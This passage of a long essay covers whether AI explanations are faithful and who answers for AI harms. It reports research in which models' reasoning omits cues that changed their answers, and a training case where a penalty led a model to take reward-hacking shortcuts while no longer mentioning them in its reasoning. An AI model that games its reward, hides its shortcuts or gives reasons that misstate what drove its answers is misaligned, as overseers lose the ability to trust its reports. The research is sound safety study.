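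Young's own tests covered 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent to 89.9 percent across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge cues more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent this time, but this is weak evidence of progress because Young's cues were more explicit than Chen's, he counted acknowledgements more generously, and the model may have changed.

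How often a model's reasoning appears to acknowledge a cue depends heavily on how researchers count. When the cue was the professor's opinion, a method that began by searching for phrases like "the professor believes" found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of cases. An AI judge that looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor found them in only 53.9 percent. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not make clear that his opinion had determined the answer. Similarly, a doctor who writes "AI result also noted" in a patient's file can leave it unclear whether that result determined the decision.

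Doctors and patients usually read only the final answer, which is even less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The final answers often omitted the cue that had changed the result, although any short answer has to leave something out.

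These tests may make models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But it also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer.

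An investigator who asks the model for its reasons months later may get a different explanation from the one it would have given at the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats a question. Asking for an explanation may even change the decision.

### When training punishes the wrong thing

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts in training also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking such shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

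Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

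In a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the original run. The comparable run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Training made the model less likely to produce some words but no less likely to take the shortcuts. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything. Similarly, if a company trained a medical model to give reasons that doctors approve of, the reasons might improve without any change in the recommendations.

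Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which avoids this problem. But future models may do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

### Do the reasons predict anything?

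The best case for trusting models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They prefer this test to planted cues, which they argue will reveal less and less because better models fall for them less often.

In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether he has heart disease. A second model receives this decision and predicts what the first will decide about another patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. The score is the improvement from the explanations as a share of the largest improvement possible. If predictions are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them,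 the score is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30 percent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. So these models seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, as people did when they chose between homes in the experiments by Morris and colleagues.

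But even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, and between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A person who did this would have broken the commitment implied by her reason, and anyone who knew of both decisions could point that out.

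A person turned down by a system may want to know whether fixing the stated problem would change the result. Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using short profiles of films and other subjects. A model picked one profile to answer a question, then named a fact missing from a profile it had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again.

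In one group of three small models, adding the fact that the model had called missing changed its choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. There was no clear difference in a second group of models, or when the first group had six options instead of four. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact that the model had called missing. Larger models may well do better. Still, a job applicant who spends a year getting the experience a chatbot said she lacked can't be sure that it would have changed the decision.

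Developers can avoid some of these problems by making the program derive its decision from the reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system called VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials. Software that follows the rules of logic works out whether a patient is eligible, and records each step, any assumptions it made and which changes would reverse the result. A language model then puts this record into prose for the doctor. The prose could still contain mistakes, but the doctor can check it against the record. This approach suits clinical trials because they have written entry criteria, whereas nobody has a complete list of criteria for deciding whether a shadow on a lung is suspicious.

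### Who stands behind the reasons?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that even if a program's reasons are sound and did produce its recommendation, they cannot justify anything until a person accepts responsibility for them.

Their argument begins with the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They add the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an action by which a speaker takes on commitments. Someone who tells you that a pipe is copper has to accept that it conducts electricity, and defend the claim if challenged. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to pick up his favourite toy and leave, does not really mean it. If machines cannot be responsible for anything, they cannot take on such commitments, and so they cannot assert anything.

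Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can conclude that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has no idea what follows from its squawk and cannot defend it. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like this, and that it is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it. They suggest that people rarely notice this because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

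A person who vouches for a machine cannot then pass the responsibility back to it. If someone disputes the result and she replies only that "the machine said so", she is excusing herself rather than justifying the claim. To justify it, she has to give reasons for relying on the machine, though she need not explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady accept that it can be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have watched the machine perform reliably over time. They also warn that people may unfairly hold an operator to claims she never agreed to vouch for or had no way to check.

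They are persuasive about commitment, but "worthless" is too strong. A reliable parrot gives a listener evidence even if nobody has vouched for it, though she is responsible for how she uses that evidence. Some reasons do not depend on anyone's word. If the doctor opens last year's scan, measures the nodule herself and finds that it has grown, that growth is her reason for the biopsy, whether a colleague or a chatbot told her to look. The testimony gap matters when she relies on the program for something she has not checked, such as a claim that nodules like this are usually malignant.

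### Machines built to answer

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks people cannot so easily avoid treating chatbots as speakers. He imagines an assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, which is the start time in Hong Kong, and then promises to be more careful. Statements and promises create obligations to a particular person, here the user, and Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a stand-in for its owner does not explain these obligations. So either chatbots do not really speak, or people need a broader idea of responsibility. He prefers the second, whereas Sparrow and Flenady in effect choose the first.

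Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, made a related proposal in 2021. He worried that technology can break the connection to the world that people need to live meaningful lives. This can happen when a machine's behaviour makes no sense to the people around it. Tigard proposed designing some devices, such as robotic assistants and personal AI programs, for "technological answerability", which he defined as the capacity to recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. People could then get answers from the machines themselves and would be less cut off from the world.

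In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf applies a similar idea to robots that look after patients. He separates the reasons behind an action from the quality of the explanation, which should be understandable and morally sound. He argues that patients may be entitled to demand explanations from a care robot, and that people can meaningfully treat it as answerable even though it is not accountable in the way a human is. He concedes that current robots can be sincere only in a minimal sense.

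Suppose a man in a nursing home asks a robot for a painkiller at six in the evening, and the robot refuses. When he asks why, it replies that he had his last dose at four and that his doctor requires at least four hours between doses. This explanation is useful to him, especially if the only nurse on duty is busy, and Tigard is right that a silent refusal would be worse. But if he says that the pain is much worse than yesterday and asks whether the rule should still apply, he needs someone who can reconsider it. The robot could call the nurse, but it could not take responsibility for an exception.

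Tigard's term refers to the ability to answer, not the obligation to do so. The robot has some of this ability but no such obligation. A doctor who relies on an opaque program is obliged to answer but lacks the ability. One possible solution is for the machine to supply the reasons and a person to take responsibility for them. Whether this works depends on what the person does with the reasons.

### Adopting a reason or repeating it

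An AI program recommends a biopsy to two doctors with similar patients, in each case because the nodule has ragged edges and has grown since last year. The first doctor compares the scans. She agrees that the edges are ragged, but finds that the nodule only looks larger because last year's scan was taken at a different angle. She still recommends a biopsy because of the edges, and when her patient asks about his old scar, she can show him that it is on the other side. The second doctor reads both reasons aloud without comparing the scans, so she has to ask the program when her patient asks about his scar.

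The first doctor has made one of the program's reasons her own, because she knows what supports it, can answer a question that the program's output doesn't cover, and could say what would change her mind. The second doctor can do none of this, even if what she repeats is true. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were in the same position as the second doctor when the judge asked for real cases and they submitted more text from ChatGPT.

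Requiring people to write down their reasons does not ensure they will be like the first doctor. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions for their proposals, some of which were flawed. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often repeated the AI's stated benefits, such as better flow, without asking whether the change suited their proposal. The few who thought harder about their own argument still missed the flaw. When a suggestion included a made-up theory, students' most common reason was that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. They paid less attention to whether the theory was true.

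People can also feel that an AI's words are their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI's version of it. They preferred the AI's version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said that it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they were probably not just saving effort. Some may have found a reason they already held but had never put well, while others may have found a better reason than the one they had.

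An AI system's stated reasons sometimes hardly affect what people decide. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, then asked them whether pushing him would be right. When ChatGPT argued for pushing him, 70 percent approved, compared with 27 percent when it argued against. When the researchers removed the arguments and left only the advice, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, not significantly different from those with arguments. Advice that the researchers attributed to a human moral adviser had similar effects.

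People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 out of 6 on average) than when it didn't (3.49). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and justify it to themselves afterwards. If so, someone who cites the chatbot's argument may be citing something that did not affect her choice. Moral dilemmas are an unusual case, though. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that AI-written reasons for or against an answer changed how plausible people thought it was.

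Reading an AI's reasons may also crowd out what a person already knows, according to *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). To produce some of the reasoning in that study, the researchers had a model condense a long chain of thought into three reasons for the final decision, and told it to write as if it were working things out in the moment. A doctor who reads such a text could easily take it for an even-handed weighing of the evidence, when it is an argument for one conclusion.

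These experiments recorded what people accepted, preferred or wrote, but nobody questioned the participants in person about the reasons they had taken from an AI. The programming experiments come closer, because participants had to answer questions about code that AI had helped them write, and most of their answers were right. This is some evidence that people can understand and explain work that AI helped them produce, although code is easier to check than a judgement about a patient or a job applicant.

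Once an operator has checked a reason, it usually matters less whether the reason was faithful, but checking protects people less well against unfair treatment. Suppose a chatbot marks April down because of her name, but gives as its reason that she has changed jobs three times in five years. Herbert checks her application, finds this is true, and decides it is a good reason not to hire her. He can now sincerely defend the decision in his own words. He would discover the problem only if he or someone else noticed that the chatbot had recommended other people who changed jobs just as often.

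## Can people answer for what they cannot explain?

Sometimes an AI system hurts someone and nobody can explain why. Maximilian Kiener thinks the people who built and used it still owe an answer and can usually give one. His argument begins with a road accident that does not involve AI.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the special sorrow people feel about harm they caused. Kiener uses it to ask what the driver owes the child's family. He assumes that the driver was careful, meant no harm and could not have foreseen the accident. Kiener still holds that the driver is answerable, because he caused the harm and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener calls this kind of answerability strict because those two conditions are enough, without any fault.

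Under the second condition, the baker's customers owe him no explanation for going to the new shop across the street. They caused his loss, but they had no duty to guard against it.

The child's parents can ask the driver what happened, what precautions he took and whether he accepts that he owes them something. Even if they already know that he was careful, they are entitled to hear it from him. Strict liability in law is harsher, because a person who is strictly liable may have to pay or accept punishment however careful she was, whereas the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

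### The next best thing

Kiener uses an idea of John Gardner's to connect the accident to the duty to answer. Gardner argued that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, if a parent has a reason to take her children to the beach today but does not, she should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise.

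The driver does not quite fit this pattern, because he did everything his duty required. Kiener acknowledges this and extends the idea to cover him. The driver took precautions to keep people safe, but a child was hit anyway, so the outcome still fell short of his aim. For Kiener, the next best thing is for him to answer for the accident, which recognises that the parents have a right to question him. If he instead called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect for the family and hurt them again, a second injury that philosophers call expressive harm.

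Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how people think about such accidents, but admits that it is not conclusive proof. Someone could reply that the driver owes the parents the compassion any decent person would show, and that this is enough to make indifference wrong. But compassion, unlike Kiener's theory, does not explain why the parents need to hear from him in particular.

In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) turns the case into a "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true, and defends strict answerability as the best solution. His earlier article, *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), responds to the objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. The idea can look contradictory because answering means giving one's reasons, and the driver had no reason to hit a child. But he did have reasons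 for taking that road at that speed, and the parents can ask about those.

### An engineer, an owner and a crash

Kiener applies his two conditions to a self-driving car crash. Carol, an engineer, designed the car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet, and he trusts the car to cope with the weather. One foggy day the car detects a gap, speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because nobody can divide it into her part and his.

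Kiener also considers cases where the causes combine differently. In one, a fault in Carol's system and Dan's settings would each have been enough to cause the crash. Both people are fully answerable, since a second cause does not excuse the first. In another, Dan's settings cause the crash, but if they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Kiener thinks only Dan has to answer to the victims. Other people who ride in these cars would still want to ask Carol about the backup, and Kiener can allow this because he does not claim that people are answerable only if they meet his conditions.

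Whether sharing the causation reduces what each person owes depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each contributed less in the fog than they would have if either had been enough to cause the crash alone. If it means making a difference, they each contributed more, because the crash in the fog would not have happened without both of them. Kiener does not choose between these theories. He thinks the size of a person's contribution may affect how strong her duty to answer is and whom the victims should ask first, but not whether she has the duty.

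A real self-driving car also depends on testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and executives, who all have some duty to guard against crashes. Many of them will have contributed to any given crash, so Kiener argues that AI leads to "responsibility abundance" rather than a responsibility gap. Victims cannot in practice hold everyone answerable, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

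The charge of injustice is more convincing against punishing people than against asking them to explain. It would be unfair to punish one engineer out of forty for a crash that all of them helped to cause, but asking her what happened does her little wrong. The widow of a man who died in the crash would probably care more about finding someone who knows what happened than about seeing someone punished.

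Having many answerable people can even help her. Carol can explain why the car sped up and Dan can explain why it skidded, so together they can give her a full explanation. They can do this only because Carol can trace the fault, which she might not be able to do if it were in a learned model.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

One way out of the dilemma is Kiener's 2022 proposal that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI simply by declaring that they are. Similarly, someone who promises to help a friend move house takes on a duty that she may not have had before. Kiener argued that victims have an interest in being owed an answer, because this treats what happened to them as more than a natural misfortune. Only people involved in building or using the system could make such a declaration. If a stranger did, the victims might well feel insulted.

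Kiener limited the proposal to answering and did not extend it to blame. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested that military commanders should accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objected that blame requires fault, and that a commander who has done nothing wrong cannot become blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame.

A similar objection to his own proposal is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. The comparison with promises partly meets this objection, since Carol can commit herself to investigating the crash and telling the widow what she finds, just as she could promise anything else. But an apology makes sense only if Carol was already responsible for something.

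Strict answerability gives Kiener a better reply. If it exists, Carol was answerable from the moment of the crash, along with many other people. By taking responsibility, she permits the victims to hold her answerable without being unfair to her. His 2025 book draws on the waiving of state immunity, a legal practice that seems to work the same way. A state that waives its immunity allows a foreign court to hear a claim against it, but the waiver does not create the wrong the claim is about.

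This version is more plausible than the original, and it would spare the widow from being sent from one office to another. It still depends on somebody volunteering, though Kiener has suggested making it a condition of certain jobs. It also gives the volunteer no new information.

### Does an answer need a judgement behind it?

David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable at all, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. As Kiener explains it, a harm reflects someone's judgement if he still endorses his reason for the act afterwards, or if it makes sense for him to review how he decided and change something to prevent a similar harm. The driver had no reason to hit anyone, and since he drove well, he has nothing to change.

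People can reasonably disagree about the driver, but that matters less for Carol and Dan. Even if neither was at fault, because nobody could have known how the software and the tyres would behave together, both still have good reason to review their decisions after the crash. Carol can test the software in fog, and Dan can change his tyres. So they seem answerable on Shoemaker's view as well as on Kiener's.

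If the software is an opaque model, Carol has the same reason to look back but may not find what she needs to change. She could train the model on more foggy roads and hope this helps. Even if Shoemaker is wrong about the driver, his condition is useful here because it helps us ask whether someone who answers for a failure can do anything differently next time.

### Philosophers who see no new gap

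Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that AI has not fundamentally changed the moral and legal ideas people already use to assign responsibility. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) argues that technology does not create a gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the reasoning. On this view, if people can trace the harm to a responsible human, they can hold that human responsible. If they cannot, and it is not appropriate to hold the machine responsible either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so there is no gap.

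Like Königs's argument, this answers people who want someone to blame better than it answers the patient who asks what in his scan led to the program's result. His question has a true answer, and he is missing something if nobody can give it to him.

Tigard also sees responsibility as a set of flexible practices that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this approach to the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are responsible because others respond to them with attitudes such as resentment. On the older view, it is right to resent people only if they already have certain capacities, such as control over what they do. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found that those who believe in a gap start from capacities, while Tigard and Coeckelbergh start from practices and see no gap. The two groups hardly engage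 with each other's work, partly because they disagree about what a gap would be.

One difficulty with starting from practices is that toddlers would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them. Defenders reply that the blame must also be fitting. Kiener does not fit clearly into either group, since he sets conditions that a person must meet but does not include control or foresight among them.

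In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply to Robert Sparrow, who in 2007 imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly stand trial for this, because the designers could not predict it, the commander did not order it, and punishment means nothing to a machine. Simpson and Müller compare such weapons to child soldiers, who are also only partly capable of making their own decisions. They point out that nobody excuses Joseph Kony, whose militia abducted and armed children in central Africa, on the grounds that the children did the killing. A person who gives a dangerous task to someone or something unfit for it is responsible for the result.

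Simpson and Müller accept that there is a smaller gap, but it concerns only blame, and ordinary engineering has it too. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years rainstorm destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They would permit autonomous weapons on similar terms, provided that the weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and that the risk is as low as the technology allows.

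On Kiener's view, the bridge's engineer may owe the bereaved an answer even though she was not at fault. She can give a good one by telling them how much water she designed the bridge to withstand, why she chose that limit and how the flood broke the piers. The makers of an opaque weapon could explain how they chose an acceptable error rate, but not why the weapon attacked this family.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They argue that some harms are simply accidents, and that somebody is indirectly to blame for others, as a drunk person may be for what he does after losing control of himself. They see the real problem as a lack of control over machines, which exposes people to unacceptable risks. They may be right about blame, but they define the gap as a shortage of blame, so their argument does not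 cover explanations.

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they matter. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this position makes no sense, because calling something a gap already treats it as a problem. Königs could avoid the objection by dropping the word "gap" and saying that responsibility is sometimes absent and not needed, much as nobody needs to be responsible for the movements of the planets.

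Kiener suspects that people would have little need for blame if those involved in AI reliably answered for the harm it caused. Blame would still be appropriate when their answers revealed a fault. A great deal therefore depends on how much their answers contain.

### How often can the same answer serve?

In Kiener's view, the lorry driver can simply answer that he did his best and failed. An operator could similarly say that she took due care and the AI system failed. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what happened and how many times she has had to give it.

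Kiener's theory does not help the patient with the flagged scan, who is still deciding whether to have a biopsy and wants to know what the program found. Its two conditions apply only once somebody has suffered harm, and nothing has failed yet. Kiener could agree that the doctor owes this patient an explanation for some other reason, but his theory would not help her give one.

After an accident, the short answer is enough only if the facts are clear. Investigators can often work out how fast a lorry was going, whether its brakes worked and where the child came from, which gives the parents grounds to believe that the driver could not have stopped. When an opaque model makes a car speed up, Carol can show the victims which tests she ran, but if nobody knows what went wrong, it is hard to tell whether those were the right tests. Kiener recognises that answering is often an open-ended inquiry,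 so he would not let Carol stop at one sentence, though she may have little to add.

If the driver ran over a second child a month later, and then a third, people would stop accepting bad luck as an explanation, even if each accident looked blameless by itself. Operators of AI systems may have to explain failures much more often than drivers do, because one system can make thousands of decisions.

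Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which emergency patients can safely go home. The hospital accepts that the program will miss a serious illness in 1 of every 1,000 patients it sends home, so it expects about 5 mistakes in 5,000 patients. After each mistake, the doctor on duty can honestly tell the family that she followed the procedure and the program was wrong. But if the program makes 12 mistakes, it is probably worse than the hospital thought, because a program with the accepted error rate would make 12 or more mistakes in only about 1 in 180 groups of 5,000 such patients.

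No single family could discover this from the doctor's answer, and neither could a doctor who saw only one or two of the 12 patients. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is performing as it should. Someone has to count how many people took it and how many of them hallucinated.

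Repeated failures also change what the doctor has to answer for. She may not be able to control what the program does, but she or the hospital can decide whether to keep using it. After the fifth mistake, a family can reasonably ask why they still use it. They may be able to answer that doctors working without the program missed 20 serious illnesses in every 5,000 patients, and that doctors using it miss 12. That is a justifying reason for using the program, and the family learns far more from it than from "I took due care."

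The short answer may also lose some of its moral value. Kiener wants the driver to answer partly so that the parents know he takes their loss seriously. A family who learned that the hospital had told 11 other families the same sentence might think it was formulaic and feel the disrespect that an answer is supposed to prevent.

Answering may also help people to reflect or learn. The lorry driver has nothing to learn, because Kiener assumes that he did everything right. Kiener expects more of people who work on AI, and says that each of them must consider how even small oversights and decisions contributed to the harm. Tigard also thinks learning is a large part of the purpose of answering. In a passage that Vallor and Vierkant quote, he says that people often hold others to account to help them learn from their mistakes. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he observes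 that someone hurt by a friend's carelessness may show that he is upset so that the friend will apologise and behave differently in future.

The friend can behave differently because he knows what he did wrong. Someone who knows only that a system failed may learn the wrong lesson. Carol might blame fog for the model's error when a shadow on the road caused it, and spend months on a precaution that makes no difference. A doctor who has faced one grieving family might start overruling the program whenever it recommends discharge, and keep people in the hospital who are well enough to leave.

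People can still learn something from failures they cannot explain, if they have enough of them to compare. An engineer who looked at all 12 of the hospital's mistakes might notice that nine of the patients were over 80. If far fewer than three-quarters of all the patients the hospital sent home were that old, she would have good reason to suspect that the program is worse at judging older people, and the hospital could stop using it for them while she investigated. But the engineer could not have seen the pattern after the first mistake, or probably the second, so the doctor who spoke to those patients' families could tell them only that she had taken care.

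## What arrangements keep people able to answer?

An engineer can find a pattern in the emergency program's mistakes only if somebody has the job of collecting them. Several proposals try to specify in advance what the people involved with an AI system must know and be able to do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour one called meaningful human control.

### Two conditions for control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it soon became central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a general standard for designing AI systems. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for what they do when they act through a mechanism that is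 their own and that responds to reasons. A man speeding to work controls his car in this sense if he would slow down for a child near the road, but a man having a seizure at the wheel does not, because no reason would change what his foot does.

The condition called tracking applies this idea to a whole system, including the people and the organisation around the machine. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the machine does not have to grasp those reasons itself, because humans can. Suppose a flagged patient takes blood thinners, which make a biopsy dangerous, but the program receives only his scan. The hospital still tracks this reason if a nurse asks every patient about medication and can stop the biopsy, but not if the booking software schedules a biopsy after every flag and nobody asks.

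Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, building or using it knows enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person must also realise that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does, and be able to meet that responsibility. A hospital fails this condition if its engineer knows that the program misses illness in old people but thinks patients are not her concern, while the doctors would care but don't know about the problem.

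The conditions require more parties to answer than the usual way of assigning responsibility does, as a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows. An Uber test car in automated mode hit a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. She could explain why she did not brake, but not why the test was taking place. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the car was on that road because Uber wanted to test features that were not yet safe, and because Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. They conclude that Uber and the state also owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

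### Who must know what in a hospital

In a hospital that uses a program to read scans, different people hear different questions, so they need different knowledge.

| Person | What he or she must know | A question this helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Which patients and images the program handles badly, and whether her job is to check its result or only to act on it | Why do you want me to have a biopsy? |
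| Head of radiology | How often the program is wrong in this hospital, and how often doctors were wrong without it | Why do you still use it? |
| Technical staff | Which version ran on which day, and how to recover an old result | Is this the score the doctor saw? |
| Developer | Which patients' scans went into training and testing | Did you test it on people over 80? |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that a doctor who has to answer to patients should keep both the ability and the motivation to understand the program and explain her decision. For the same reason, they want civil servants to be able to explain what their agency does, without leaving this to contractors and IT experts. Both demands go further than tracing taken literally, which requires only one suitable person anywhere along the chain and might be met by a developer on another continent.

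Meaningful human control is a good remedy for long chains in which people do not know their own part. To draw up the table, the welfare agency would have to find out who decided to divide annual incomes by 26, and tell the caseworker whether she is checking claims or only delivering results. Meaningful human control helps less with opaque models, because it is unclear how much the doctor has to understand. If she must know what led to each result, the hospital cannot use an opaque program for any diagnosis she has to explain. If she only needs to know the program's limits, the hospital can use it, but the accountability gap remains.

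### How would anyone measure it?

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no generally accepted definition and that there is no consensus on how to put it into practice. The United States has criticised the term as subjective. The same machine can also count as under control by one existing definition but not by another. Liu and Xu would reserve the final decision for a human in every high-risk use, such as robotic surgery. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some machines can be under control without supervision, and give the example of a self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read and little unpredictable traffic.

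Tracking can be partly tested. A hospital could run an invented patient through its booking process, first without blood thinners and then with them, and see whether the biopsy still goes ahead. But someone has to choose which reasons to test. A hospital manager may want shorter waiting lists, while a frightened patient wants more time to think. A system that hurries him into surgery responds well to the manager's reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose mapping everyone involved and how far the system reflects each person's reasons. Such a map would expose the conflict, but people would still have to decide whose reasons should take priority.

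Tracing raises a similar difficulty because its definition requires "sufficient" knowledge. An examiner could give doctors some scans that the program is known to misread and count how many errors they catch, but somebody has to set the pass mark. In a different context, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against letting engineers alone decide how safe a machine must be, since experts may sincerely think they have done enough when the public would disagree. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion. The same warning applies to a hospital that lets its software supplier decide how much a doctor needs to know.

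No study yet seems to show that organisations designed this way answer people better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci left the question of how far the approach closes the gaps to later research. Four years later, *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) found that the main problems of regulating and operating these vehicles remained open despite much academic work. The paper drew on a workshop of specialists from several fields, and its two authors were at Delft University of Technology, where much of the theory comes from.

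Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests an easier standard to meet. He thinks people who use opaque systems in medicine or war should at first see themselves as handlers, like dog handlers. A sniffer dog's handler can explain how it trained, what distracts it and why she brought it to this airport, even though she cannot say what it smelled in a suitcase. She is also clearly the one who has to answer if it bites someone.

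Wood also wants handlers to be clear about what they trust a system to do. He cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman showing that people who ask whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. These qualities don't always go together. A weapon that strikes its targets less reliably may be more ethical if that is because it holds back when civilians are near.

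The comparison with dogs makes the operator's role clear without overstating what she can know. Wood grants that it fails in places. A handler gets to know one dog over years, but a supplier can replace a hospital's program overnight, and this difference matters a lot for whether doctors can answer for decisions made with it. His case rests on the analogy, so we don't yet know whether doctors who think of themselves as handlers would understand their programs any better.

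### Tools for disagreeing

Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks argued that the real problem is a lack of control over machines. Veluwenkamp has since worked with Stefan Buijsman on a way to restore some of that control. In *Design for operator contestability* (2025), they argue that designers have a duty to give operators the means to challenge a system's decisions. They call their method Design for Defeaters.

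A defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you no longer have good reason to think it is red, though it still may be. If a friend who painted the wall tells you it is white, you have reason to think it is not red. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman want systems to supply both kinds of defeater, those that challenge the data behind a result and those that challenge the conclusion.

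For the doctor, a challenge to the data might be a notice that last year's scan was taken at a different angle, so the nodule may only appear to have grown. A challenge to the conclusion might be a second reader's opinion that the nodule is harmless. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman apply their method to recruitment and self-driving cars. Herbert would need tools for uncovering bias against applicants like April, and a driver would need to receive a challenge within seconds. They add that, besides information, operators need the authority to act on a challenge and the mental capacity to deal with it in the time they have. The airline desk agent lacked that authority and could only read the passenger his new booking.

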